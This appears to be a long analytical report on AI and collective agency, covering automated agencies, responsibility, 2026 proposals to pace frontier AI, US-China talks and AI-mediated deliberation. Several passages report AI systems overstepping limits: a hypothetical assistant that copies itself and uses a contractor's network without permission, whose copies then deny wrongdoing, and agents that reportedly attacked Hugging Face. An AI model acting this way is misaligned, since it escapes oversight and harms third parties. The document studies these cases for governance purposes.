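The agency can meet List's conditions for being an agent at every step. It still has a picture of the world, aims, and a way of acting on them. It may become more coherent, like the hypothetical democracy that automated its offices. It will probably also inspect more homes. To this extent, Runciman and Sandberg are right that the change is a continuation.

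People lose the power to set, contest and revise the agency's aims gradually. Formally, people inside the agency lose the power to set its priorities at step 9, when AI systems hold two of the three votes. But the single AI commissioner already has considerable influence at step 8. If the two human commissioners disagree on 30% of questions, the AI commissioner decides those questions.

In practice, people may lose this power at step 7, while all three commissioners are still human. Suppose damp is making thousands of tenants ill. The commissioners could vote to put damp ahead of fire risks, but the inspection reports, the complaints and the agenda now all come from AI systems. If these systems treat damp as minor, the commissioners may never consider the change. Having a commissioner visit a few homes each month would be a cheap safeguard.

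The ability to contest decisions depends mainly on step 6. An AI complaints officer might answer tenants faster and more patiently than the person it replaced. But it may apply the same standard that produced the decision, so a tenant who objects to the standard itself must be able to appeal elsewhere, such as to a court.

The power to revise the agency's aims can survive even step 10, because it lies mostly outside the agency. Parliament can amend the statute, appoint new commissioners or close the agency. To use this power well, Parliament needs independent information about what the agency does and people who can still inspect a home.

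The order of replacement also matters, so the share of jobs that people hold is a poor guide to how much control they have. If AI systems take the commissioners' seats first, people lose their majority after two replacements. Eight of the ten staff are then still human, but they carry out priorities that the AI commissioners can set without them. In the original order, the three human commissioners could still direct the agency after seven replacements if they had good independent information.

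It is more useful to look at the level at which people decide. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) uses the political economist Elinor Ostrom's distinction between three levels of rules. In an inspection agency, operational rules govern daily work, such as which home to inspect on Tuesday. Collective-choice rules govern how the agency makes its policies, and constitutional rules determine who has the authority to make them. AI systems could take over all the operational work while people kept control of the other two levels. If people kept only the constitutional level, they could still change the agency's direction, but only if they noticed that it needed changing.

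A state with one automated agency can still be a collective agent, because citizens can still set the agency's aims through parliament. If the courts, the auditors and parliament's own staff were automated in the same way, far fewer people outside the agency could correct it. A state that no longer needed people's work would also have less reason to listen to them.

### Blame in a mixed organisation

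Suppose an AI inspector that is a member of an organisation approves a home with a faulty boiler, and a tenant dies. Philosophers discussed organisations of this kind at *Artificial Intelligence and Collective Agency*, a 2025 workshop held in Oxford by the Institute for Ethics in AI. Topics included whether AI systems could be members of group agents and how this would affect a group's responsibility. According to the institute's agenda, David Storrs-Fox gave the opening talk, on whether a group agent with both human and AI members can be blameworthy.

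The law can give part of an answer without settling the philosophical question. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* separates legal agency, the ability to create or change rights and duties by acting, from moral agency, which depends on an agent's intentions. It classifies the legal agency of corporations and states as conventional and their moral agency as contested. The housing agency, or the state behind it, can therefore pay damages to the tenant's family whether it employs ten people or none.

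It is harder to say whether the agency deserves blame. The typology cites the philosopher Manuel Velasquez, who argues that actions always originate in a corporation's members and that the corporation has intentions only in an "as-if" sense. If he is right, and AI systems have no real intentions either, the responsibility gap tends to widen as the agency automates, because each replacement leaves one fewer person to blame.

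List's account allows the agency itself to be blameworthy if it can respond to moral reasons as a body. He considers the objection that organisations can do this only because their human members can, and replies that some other mechanism could also make it possible. On this view, how the agency responds to complaints matters more than how many people remain in it. It may be fit for blame if it can recognise that it wronged the tenant and change its inspections for that reason, but probably not if its AI systems only try to complete as many inspections as possible.

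The other two conditions for fitness also depend on how the agency is organised. It meets the knowledge condition if its files contained earlier complaints about the boiler and it could reasonably have connected them with the inspection. It may fail the control condition if a supplier owns the inspection model and the contract forbids the agency from changing it. Much of the responsibility would then lie with the supplier and whoever signed the contract.

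Individuals may still be responsible through the three roles. In the ten-person agency, AI replaces the inspectors before the commissioners, so it takes over the enacting roles first. This leaves the people who authorised or designed the system, who are further from the event and can more easily say that they took proper care.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister in charge of public procurement. But the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the "virtual minister", and the constitution allows only people eligible for parliament to become ministers. Legally, then, Diella looks more like a tool the prime minister is responsible for than a member of the government.

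This resembles List's second condition, since a person takes responsibility for what the system does. But that person may not be the one who decides. If officials signed every contract that such a system recommended, the prime minister would be responsible for choices that neither he nor the officials had made. Someone who takes the blame for an organisation but has no practical way to redirect it does not control its aims.

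### Organisations made only of AI systems

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider organisations with no human members. They ask how AI might develop from human-level systems into a superintelligence that surpasses large organisations of people. In one of their four possible routes, many human-level agents work together. Citing List and Pettit, they suggest that these agents could form group agents, such as fully automated corporations, whose beliefs and goals differ from those of their members.

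These corporations might need less hierarchy than human ones. A human chief executive can talk to only a few people a day, so information passes through layers of managers, whereas an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. Human groups benefit from having specialists, so Genewein and colleagues leave open how much a group of near-identical systems would gain from working together. They note that today's AI groups often specialise only superficially and get much of their efficiency from doing many tasks at once.

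They also describe agents that coordinate through auctions and prices, without a central authority. Such a market might solve problems that no single agent could, but its agents, like the two polluting countries, would have no procedure for choosing anything together.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that AI agents in an evaluation had coordinated through a shared message board. In *The Hermon Moment*, Grinbaum (2026) finds that these agents were more than a collection of individuals. They developed conventions, such as markers for claiming a resource or stopping an operation, and some later agents treated the resulting expectations as reasons to act. Projects also outlasted individual agents, because coordinators handed on their work.

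Grinbaum still thinks the collective on the message board falls short of group agency, because its membership kept changing, its boundaries were porous, and it had no unified procedure for making decisions and no mechanism for holding it responsible. Pettit's strangers on the beach also lacked a decision procedure, but the message board came closer to group agency than they did because its conventions survived a change of members. Agents or engineers could presumably supply the missing procedure. Grinbaum also warns that blaming such a collective may draw attention away from the people who designed, deployed and supervised the AI systems.

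### Counting the members

An organisation with AI members also has to know how many AI members it has. *How to Count AIs* shows why this is hard with a story set in 2030. A man lets an AI assistant speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and an AI-run mapping service. Three months later, federal agents tell him that his network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. Some of the AI systems involved no longer exist, others deny doing anything wrong, and nobody can say which one made the decision or how many agents there were.

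The article separates two tasks, thin and thick identification. Thin identification links each action of an AI system to a person or company, so that the law can hold that person or company accountable. Thick identification sorts AI systems into lasting agents with coherent goals of their own, so that penalties can affect the agent that did the harm. Suppose Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. If the twins care only that at least one of them gets what she wants, the law has to treat them as a single agent and punish both.

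Counting copies of an AI system as separate members also affects who wins a vote. Suppose a five-member board has three human members and two AI members that are copies of one system and always vote alike. The people hold a majority of the seats, but they can outvote the copies only if they are unanimous. If each person is equally likely to vote either way, independently of the others, all three oppose the copies in one case out of eight, so the system is on the winning side 87.5% of the time. On a board of five members who all voted independently in this way, each would be on the winning side 68.75% of the time.

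The article's solution is the "A-corp", a corporation owned by humans and run by AI. An AI system would need a secure digital certificate to act for the company, for instance to sign a contract or spend money. The certificate would solve the thin problem by linking every such action to the company, and through it to its human owners.

Competition is supposed to make each A-corp, a company managed by AI systems, act as a coherent agent. AI systems need money and computing power to achieve almost any goal, so an A-corp's managers would be careful to share control only with systems that had the same goals. Companies whose managers chose badly would waste their resources and fail. Those that survived would be coherent agents with something to lose, so fines would influence them.

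If this worked, the companies would be clear examples of group agents. But according to the article, a company's goals would generally match those of its senior AI managers, who might not share the owners' goals. A court could use the certificate to identify whose company had acted, and coherent goals would make the company respond to fines. Neither would ensure that the owners had chosen those goals, let alone that anyone else had a say in them. Owners would have more control if they could cancel the certificate and appoint new managers, and if they understood the business well enough to know when to do so.

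### Rules for AI populations

Törnberg argues that researchers should study the rules under which AI agents work together, as well as the agents themselves. He proposes seven principles and illustrates them with scientific research by AI:

1. **Reciprocal contributions.** Those who run AI agents earn credits for adequate reviews of other work and spend them when they submit papers of their own.
2. **Accountable and contestable authority.** Editors keep their position only if they perform well, and they record their reasons so that others can appeal to an independent body.
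3. **Separate functions.** One process decides whether a finding is sound, and another decides how much attention it deserves.
4. **Pluralism and independence.** Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different families of models. They record their judgments before they see anyone else's.
5. **Criticism and correction.** Publication is provisional, and agents earn rewards for repeating earlier studies and finding errors.
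6. **Human direction.** People set the goals and the acceptable risks, and agents choose how to pursue them.
7. **Learning and adaptation.** People monitor how the agents behave under the rules and revise the rules accordingly.

Most of these principles come from research on human institutions, and Törnberg does not assume that they will work for AI. Human institutions often rely on reputation, which means little if someone can easily copy or replace an agent. He therefore holds the people or organisations that operate the agents accountable. He also expects agents to exploit the rules. Credits for reviewing could lead to many superficial reviews, and a system that promotes successful editors could entrench whoever succeeded first.

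He therefore proposes experiments, which are much easier with AI agents than with people. Researchers could give matched populations of agents the same models, tasks and resources, vary only the rules, and compare the results. They would have to measure separately what the agents achieve and whether the agents keep to the aims people have set, because a rule could improve one and damage the other.

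Törnberg has built a small example, MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents with machine-readable rules and a public log of decisions. It implements five of the seven principles, the first five judging by the features he lists. These mostly concern the quality of the agents' work and judgments. They do not include human direction, which would be the hardest principle to test in this way. An experiment can show whether agents pursue the goals people give them, but Törnberg accepts that it cannot show whether those goals are legitimate.

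## Whether rival states and companies can still choose a common course

People could control the aims of every organisation they belong to and still not control the combined result of what those organisations do. For example, two AI companies might both carry on when both would prefer a pause, or two countries might both pollute more than either wants. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi asks whether competition could determine the whole course of history in the same way.

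### Evolutionary futures

Assadi calls a future evolutionary if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The test is what the dominant actors would have picked before the competition began if they could have chosen deliberately. A compromise that fully satisfies nobody still counts as a choice, because the parties could have agreed to it. A chosen future can also contain competition if someone set it up for a purpose, as with elections.

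By Assadi's standard, humanity would have chosen its future even if a small group of people had decided, just once, the goals of the AI systems that ran everything, and everyone else had no part in the decision. A world could therefore avoid an evolutionary future without humanity becoming a collective subject.

Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming yields more food from the same land than hunting and gathering, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although early farmers ate worse and had more disease. The writer Jared Diamond called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it.

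He offers this only as a plausible reading of the evidence. Stone Age people also had no means of coordinating across continents, and people now have some. The case therefore shows that competition can decide something very large, but not that it will do so again.

Competition could produce an evolutionary future by settling into a stable pattern that no competitor can leave without losing ground, or by changing what the competitors want. Assadi's example of the second is a world run by digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. Minds that worked harder and cared less about anything else might win more of the work and make more copies of themselves. Eventually the population could have goals that no one at the start would have endorsed. If it then became able to choose its future, it would choose according to those goals.

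Societies today often seem free to keep practices that competition doesn't favor. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, at some cost to their economies, and constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without obviously being the most competitive ones available. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom may be temporary. Most people now live well above subsistence, but that surplus will disappear if economic growth reaches a limit and population keeps rising. Technology also changes too quickly for any one practice to drive out the others, and slower change would give competition more time to do so. Both reasons place the main danger in the distant future. AI companies face the same kind of competition, but its most important results could arrive within years.

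The political scientist Allan Dafoe uses the term value erosion for the risk that competition will permanently and drastically reduce how good the future can be. It is unclear whether an evolutionary future would have this result, because competition has also helped to produce many good things. But success in competition is different from moral worth, and it would be surprising if the two always coincided. Assadi also doubts that people can do much about value erosion, because if competition shapes history more than decisions do, a decision to stop it will probably have little effect.

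### Three conditions that could prevent it

The first condition is a world government, which could ban practices that people do not want even when they give an advantage. It would be one kind of singleton, Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. National elites might gradually hand power to international bodies, but those bodies now rely on fairly weak rewards and penalties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds that help if it finds them trying to build weapons.

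A world government could also come about by conquest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1% to about 15%. A similar acceleration today, perhaps because of AI, could raise a country's share from 15% to something like 95%. But several countries might accelerate at nearly the same time, which would leave the balance of power much as it was. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did might become a tyranny or fall apart.

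The second condition is strong multilateral coordination, in which separate actors restrain themselves by agreement. Assadi takes an example from Elinor Ostrom's research. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the fishing area into numbered spots. Each licensed fisher drew a spot by lot and then moved one place over every day, so everyone got a turn at the good ones. The fishers enforced the system themselves. It probably helped that a fisher who found another boat in his spot could see at once who had broken the rule. The Montreal Protocol achieved something similar among states.

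The third condition, a strong defensive advantage, removes the need for agreement. If attackers cannot overcome a well-defended group, that group can live as it likes and ignore its competitors. Before ships could cross the Indian Ocean reliably, the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands did not have to compete with farmers. Some writers think distances in space might one day protect groups in the same way. To safely ignore a rival's progress in AI today, a country would need a defence against everything the rival's AI might do, including attacks on the country's computers.

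### A lower bound on the probability

Assadi turns the three conditions into a formula for the probability of an evolutionary future:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination | no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage | neither of the other two)

The vertical bar means "given that". He does not argue for particular estimates, so the following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance of no world government, a 0.6 chance of no strong coordination if there is no world government, and a 0.5 chance of no strong defensive advantage if both are absent. The bound is then 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21, or 21%.

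The result is a lower bound because a world government could exist and still fail to control competition, or could control it for a million years and then break up. Dismissing the possibility requires rather confident beliefs. For example, bringing the bound down to 1% with three equal factors would require giving each condition about a 78% chance of being met if the earlier ones were not.

The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable when all three conditions are absent. There are at least three reasons to doubt this:

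- **Competition may favour what people want.** A state that teaches its people to read usually becomes richer and stronger, and most parents want their children to read anyway. If competition mainly rewarded things of this kind, the world would be uncoordinated but would not develop in a direction that almost no one would have chosen.
- **Competition may be too weak.** Rich societies can keep costly customs for a long time, as Assadi's own example of nuclear power suggests. This is a better objection over fifty years than over a million.
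- **Narrow agreements may be enough.** The Montreal Protocol restrained one group of chemicals among states that agreed on little else. Separate treaties might deal with the worst practices one at a time. If such treaties count as strong coordination, the assumption survives, but then strong coordination is easier to achieve and 0.6 may be too high.

If an evolutionary future would follow in only 80% of cases where all three conditions are absent, the 21% falls to about 17%. Assadi makes a different adjustment, for the chance that people die out or lose power to uncontrolled AI first. If that chance is 10%, the original 21% becomes about 19%. Either figure is still large enough to take seriously, but it depends on an assumption beyond the three conditions.

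### Why rational rivals fail to agree

Coordination is the one condition of the three that states and companies can work on now. Some failures to coordinate are errors of judgment. Assadi suggests that the First World War might not have happened if the leaders of Germany, Russia and Austria had understood how large a war they were starting. But rivals can also fail to agree even when they all reason well. To explain why, Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon, who asked why states fight wars that leave both sides worse off than a settlement would.

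Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and both know the first has a 60% chance of winning. The first state expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and the second expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any settlement that gives the first state between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

One obstacle is private information. If the first state has a secret weapon that raises its chance of winning to 85%, it will accept no less than 75. The second state still believes the figure is 60% and will concede no more than 70, so no deal is acceptable to both. The first state could reveal the weapon, but the second might then find a defence against it. Similarly, the United States struggles to prove that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike, because the proof could help an enemy destroy them.

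The other obstacle is the inability to commit. Both states may agree on the 60% and divide the territory to match. But once the first state holds its share, it is stronger and can demand more. A company would rely on a contract and a court, but no court can force a powerful government to comply, so the second state may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

### How AI could help or hinder agreement

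AI could reduce both obstacles. Zero-knowledge proofs are cryptographic methods that let one party prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A government might use a later version of these methods to show, without revealing the model, that a training run had stayed within an agreed limit. Inspectors could also count and track the specialised chips that large training runs need. AI advisers might help negotiators work out the consequences of a complicated offer. If AI systems themselves negotiated, they might be able to show each other their intentions more reliably than human leaders can.

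Assadi discusses two ways to address the problem of commitment. Countries could place large sums with a neutral holder and lose the money if they broke an agreement. Rivals might also jointly build "treaty bots", robots that enforce the agreement without further orders from either side. A treaty bot would enforce agreements between states as a court does between companies, provided that neither builder could secretly control it.

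The 2015 Underhanded C Contest showed how hard it could be to detect a hidden fault in another party's code. Entrants write programs that look harmless to expert readers but contain such a fault. The task in 2015 was to write software for nuclear disarmament inspections that would report only whether an object matched a real warhead. The winning program changed how much of the measurement it analysed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country that used it could have received credit for dismantling warheads when it had dismantled only fakes. Assadi applies the same caution to the popular idea that advanced AI systems will cooperate easily by reading each other's code. If those systems resemble today's neural networks, their code may be about as informative to them as a brain scan is to us.

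AI also gives rivals more to hide. An inspector can count chips, but a better training method may exist only in a few files, and a company may not know everything its own model can do. Faster progress makes this more serious because a rival can gain more from a short period of cheating.

Suppose the two AI companies agree to pause with no end date, and each looks a year ahead. Each gets 3 a month if both pause, 2 if both carry on, and 4 if it carries on while the other pauses. A company that keeps the agreement expects 12 × 3 = 36. A company that cheats gets 4 a month until its rival finds out after *m* months, and then 2 a month because both carry on. Its total is 4*m* + 2(12 − *m*) = 24 + 2*m*, which is more than 36 only if the cheating stays secret for over six months. Now suppose AI has begun to speed up AI research, so that a month of secret progress is worth 8 instead of 4. The total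 becomes 24 + 6*m*, which is more than 36 if the cheating stays secret for over two months. Inspectors would then have to detect cheating within two months instead of six to keep the agreement stable.

### The employees' letter

AI companies and governments tried several times in 2026 to control the pace of AI, and these attempts give some idea of how far rivals can deal with the two obstacles. As of July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The number later passed 1,300, according to the American think tank IFP. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

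The statement calls on the United States government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, in case they become necessary. It does not call for anyone to slow down. Its reasons closely match Assadi's argument. AI companies may soon automate AI research and lose control of the results, but each company and each country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone.

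The letter was not binding. Employees cannot commit their employers, and even the executives who signed made no promises about their companies' actions, so there was nothing to verify. OpenAI did endorse the idea as a company, writing in a statement quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also discussed this need with White House officials.

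The letter could change what people knew about one another. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed it partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" of a possible need for coordination. Whether that helps depends on what the companies want. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by continuing, whatever the others do. If so, a company that learned its rivals would like a joint pause would still carry on. But if each company would prefer to pause as long as the others did, their situation is closer to that of the countries that eradicated smallpox, and reassurance might be enough.

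The public statements fit both descriptions. The legal site Lawfare supports the less hopeful one, arguing that a company in a pause would have a huge incentive to break it and gain market power. Experts had also largely agreed on the principle before, and the companies kept competing. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for companies to pause when tests find dangerous capabilities, cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought companies should do so.

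In September the American state lawmakers chiefly responsible for three AI safety laws joined the call. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the companies to coordinate until work on safety had caught up. A state can regulate what companies do within its reach, but it cannot negotiate with China. Although these lawmakers had already bound AI companies by law, they thought coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

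### Amodei's proposal and the responses

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, although progress would still seem fast. His two main reasons were that AI was beginning to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These were the agents that had organised themselves through a shared message board.

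His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like that of employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

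Anthropic committed only to the first step. According to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*, the evaluators would get desks, badges, company laptops and permissions similar to those of the company's own risk teams. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Placing evaluators inside AI companies is a sensible first step because it addresses the problem of private information. A rival has little reason to believe a company that says it has slowed down, but it may believe an evaluator who works on site. Amodei compares the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. However, a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors, whereas a company that has invited evaluators can later remove them unless a law prevents it. Amodei therefore calls on governments to make the step compulsory for other leading companies.

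The second step raises a legal problem because antitrust law stops competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Lawfare warns that the law might condemn a pause whatever its purpose. Felstead (2025) had already argued in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust action may deter companies from cooperating on safety even when everyone would benefit. Altman answered that companies could start work on common standards without waiting for an exemption. He may be right about sharing test methods, but an agreement to limit speed is the kind that most needs legal protection.

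The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* collects reactions to the plan. Elon Musk, who leads a competing AI company, wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was correct, but neither reply included a limit on his own company's progress. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, described the plan as a cartel in which a few dominant companies would set the rules for the whole world. The investor David Sacks asked why companies that feared superintelligence did not simply agree not to build it.

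Sacks underestimates the difficulty, since each company would have to trust the others, and antitrust law may forbid an explicit agreement. Gomez's complaint is harder to answer. A pact among a few companies could be coherent and effective while giving the public no say in how fast AI should develop or what the extra time is for. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's point that commercial competition makes the risks worse but objects to leaving the remedy to the industry. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* takes a similar position in principle, holding that democratic processes, not any single laboratory, should determine the pace of AI.

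The clearest change in conduct came before Amodei's essay and without any agreement. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable model for a little over two weeks after its agents had behaved in unintended ways, and then released the model to a limited group of users. So a company can sometimes slow down alone, but a leading company can keep most of its lead through a two-week pause. The pause is therefore little evidence about whether one could stop for six months while its rivals continued.

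Lawfare quotes Anthropic as saying that such a pause would require several well-resourced companies in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each to verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Those last three terms amount to a procedure for making decisions together, which the two polluting countries lacked.

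### Rules within the United States

The United States government was the only body that could clearly bind all the American companies. Axios describes it as an industry "gatekeeper" after Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that one of its models could find and exploit security flaws that people had missed for nearly two decades.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that binding rules within the United States may be a good first step. A government can enforce rules at home without resolving distrust between states, and could try to extend them abroad later. AI Futures Project expects domestic limits to slow China as well, partly because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. This reduces the disadvantage of going first but does not remove it, since a Chinese company with its own chips and researchers could continue to advance. VOA reported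 that in late November one member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, was still calling for a law to pause advanced AI development.

### The dialogue between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China, the two governments with the most power over AI, agreed to discuss it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. The two sides also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The title of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) suggests that China emphasized progress as much as danger.

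The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, later described the aims of the talks, which Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists as avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good methods for testing advanced models, keeping human judgment in control, and warning each other of serious incidents. Most of these aims concern private information. If an AI system caused an accident that looked like an attack, a quick and believable explanation could prevent a war. But each government decides what to send through a channel, and the channel gives neither side power to bind the other.

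Neither the American nor the Chinese government had agreed to slow down. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's call, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". He also quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the call as an attempt to hold back China and protect American dominance. The suspicion is understandable, since Amodei presents pacing as a way to gain time without giving up the American lead, and Anthropic has argued elsewhere that democracies must stay ahead of authoritarian states in AI. Staying ahead may be a good policy for democracies, but in Fearon's terms it leaves China with little reason to prefer a settlement to the race.

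Trump and Xi met again in November, in Shenzhen. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Bessent said the two had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included this agreement. At the regional summit there, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

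The understanding on military AI would be hard to verify even if the two governments wrote it down. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but they cannot show whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or approved it within a second. Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations unless governments define which decisions people must make. IFP recommends using the dialogue to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities. The governments might start by agreeing on what a record of a human decision must contain and who from the other side could inspect it.

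## Whether AI could make collective decisions better

Many groups decide badly, or not at all, because deciding together is slow. In the early 2000s, people in the United States objected to the rules for allocating donated kidneys, which considered a patient's time on the waiting list and the years of life a transplant would probably add. After many rounds of public consultation, officials adopted a ten-variable formula that doctors and patient groups widely praised, but the process took 20 years. The essay *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) uses this case to ask what faster tools could achieve.

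The essay starts from a trilemma that the political scientist James Fishkin described. Democracies try to count everyone equally, include as many people as possible, and have them think carefully about the issues, but they struggle to do all three. A national vote is equal and inclusive but involves little discussion. An online forum lets many people argue but gives organised groups more influence. A citizens' assembly, made up of ordinary people chosen by lot, combines equality with careful discussion but leaves nearly everyone out.

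If AI eased this trade-off, people might make better collective decisions than they ever have. AI systems could look for statements that opposing sides accept, turn thousands of comments into something a government can use, and bargain for people who have no time to do it themselves.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested an AI mediator built at Google DeepMind. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, a leading theorist of democratic discussion. It works as follows:

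1. About five participants each spend five minutes writing a private opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election, using a rule that stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. Participants see the leading drafts.
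5. Participants rank these drafts themselves, and each writes a private criticism of the winner.
6. The system uses the opinions and criticisms to produce revised statements in the same way. Participants rank these too, then choose between the best original and the best revision.

A round takes about 15 minutes. The simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to participants' approval of the statements.

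The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom and a language model that is now several generations old, so the results don't measure what current models can do. In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member acted as mediator, with some training and the promise of a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. Participants chose the model's statement over the human mediator's 56% of the time. The model's statements were about 20 words longer, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators were amateurs, and professionals might have done better.

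Groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of members on each side of an issue, which grew by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share that was unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement didn't change in a comparison experiment where people only read one another's opinions. But it seemed to grow when a group preferred the human mediator's statement, so the benefit may come from mediation in general rather than from AI.

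The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as majority ones. The minority made up 29% of divided groups on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

Tessler and colleagues then repeated the procedure with 200 people representative of the British population, in three weekly one-hour sessions. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. Unlike in most citizens' assemblies, participants heard no experts, and the machine did not check facts.

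These experiments measured agreement on one question at a time, which is closer to coherence than to either of the other two properties. A group could endorse a statement in favour of lower taxes in its first round and one in favour of free childcare in its second, much like List and Pettit's political party. Nobody tested whether a group's statements were consistent. The experiments also did not measure capacity to act, since no group had to carry anything out.

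### From five people to a thousand

Human mediators can manage five opinions but not a thousand, so AI could help most in large groups, but the evidence there is less encouraging. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions, one about tariffs and the other about how AI is changing their lives, and had several language models summarise them. Every model did worse at representing people who considered their view a minority one than at representing everyone else. Being represented in the summary is a precondition for human control of aims, because people can hardly influence a decision if the summary leaves out their views.

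*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests mediating in stages. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The AI system would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could inspect the statements at every stage, which would make mistakes easier to find. According to the essay, the method still needs testing.

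One risk to test for is that a minority could outvote the majority. If every stage simply followed its majority, a view would prevail with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters. That is 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 of the 1,000 residents, or 21.6%. A mediator that gave minorities their due weight at every table would reduce this risk, but small errors at the tables could still add up.

### Agreement on wording

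Everyone may accept a statement that commits them to nothing. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* defines common ground as propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing them deeply. People at a town meeting might unanimously endorse "safer streets for everyone" without agreeing on which road to close or who should pay.

*Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this problem on a public website where AI agents deliberate for their users. The study compared ten ways of producing a group statement in ten of the site's discussions. Two language models judged how well each statement represented the participants, compared with a simple AI summary, and how easily a government could act on it, on a scale from 1 to 5.

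| Method | Preferred to the simple summary | Ease of acting on it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements (the site's own method) | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One AI model writes a statement and is told to be specific | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |

Each cell shows one figure from each of the two judges. Both found the specific statement easier to act on but less representative. One thought it much less representative and the other only slightly, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain, particularly since no human users took part in the judging. Representativeness bears on human control of aims. Ease of acting on a statement bears on a precondition for capacity to act, because officials cannot carry out a statement that names no action.

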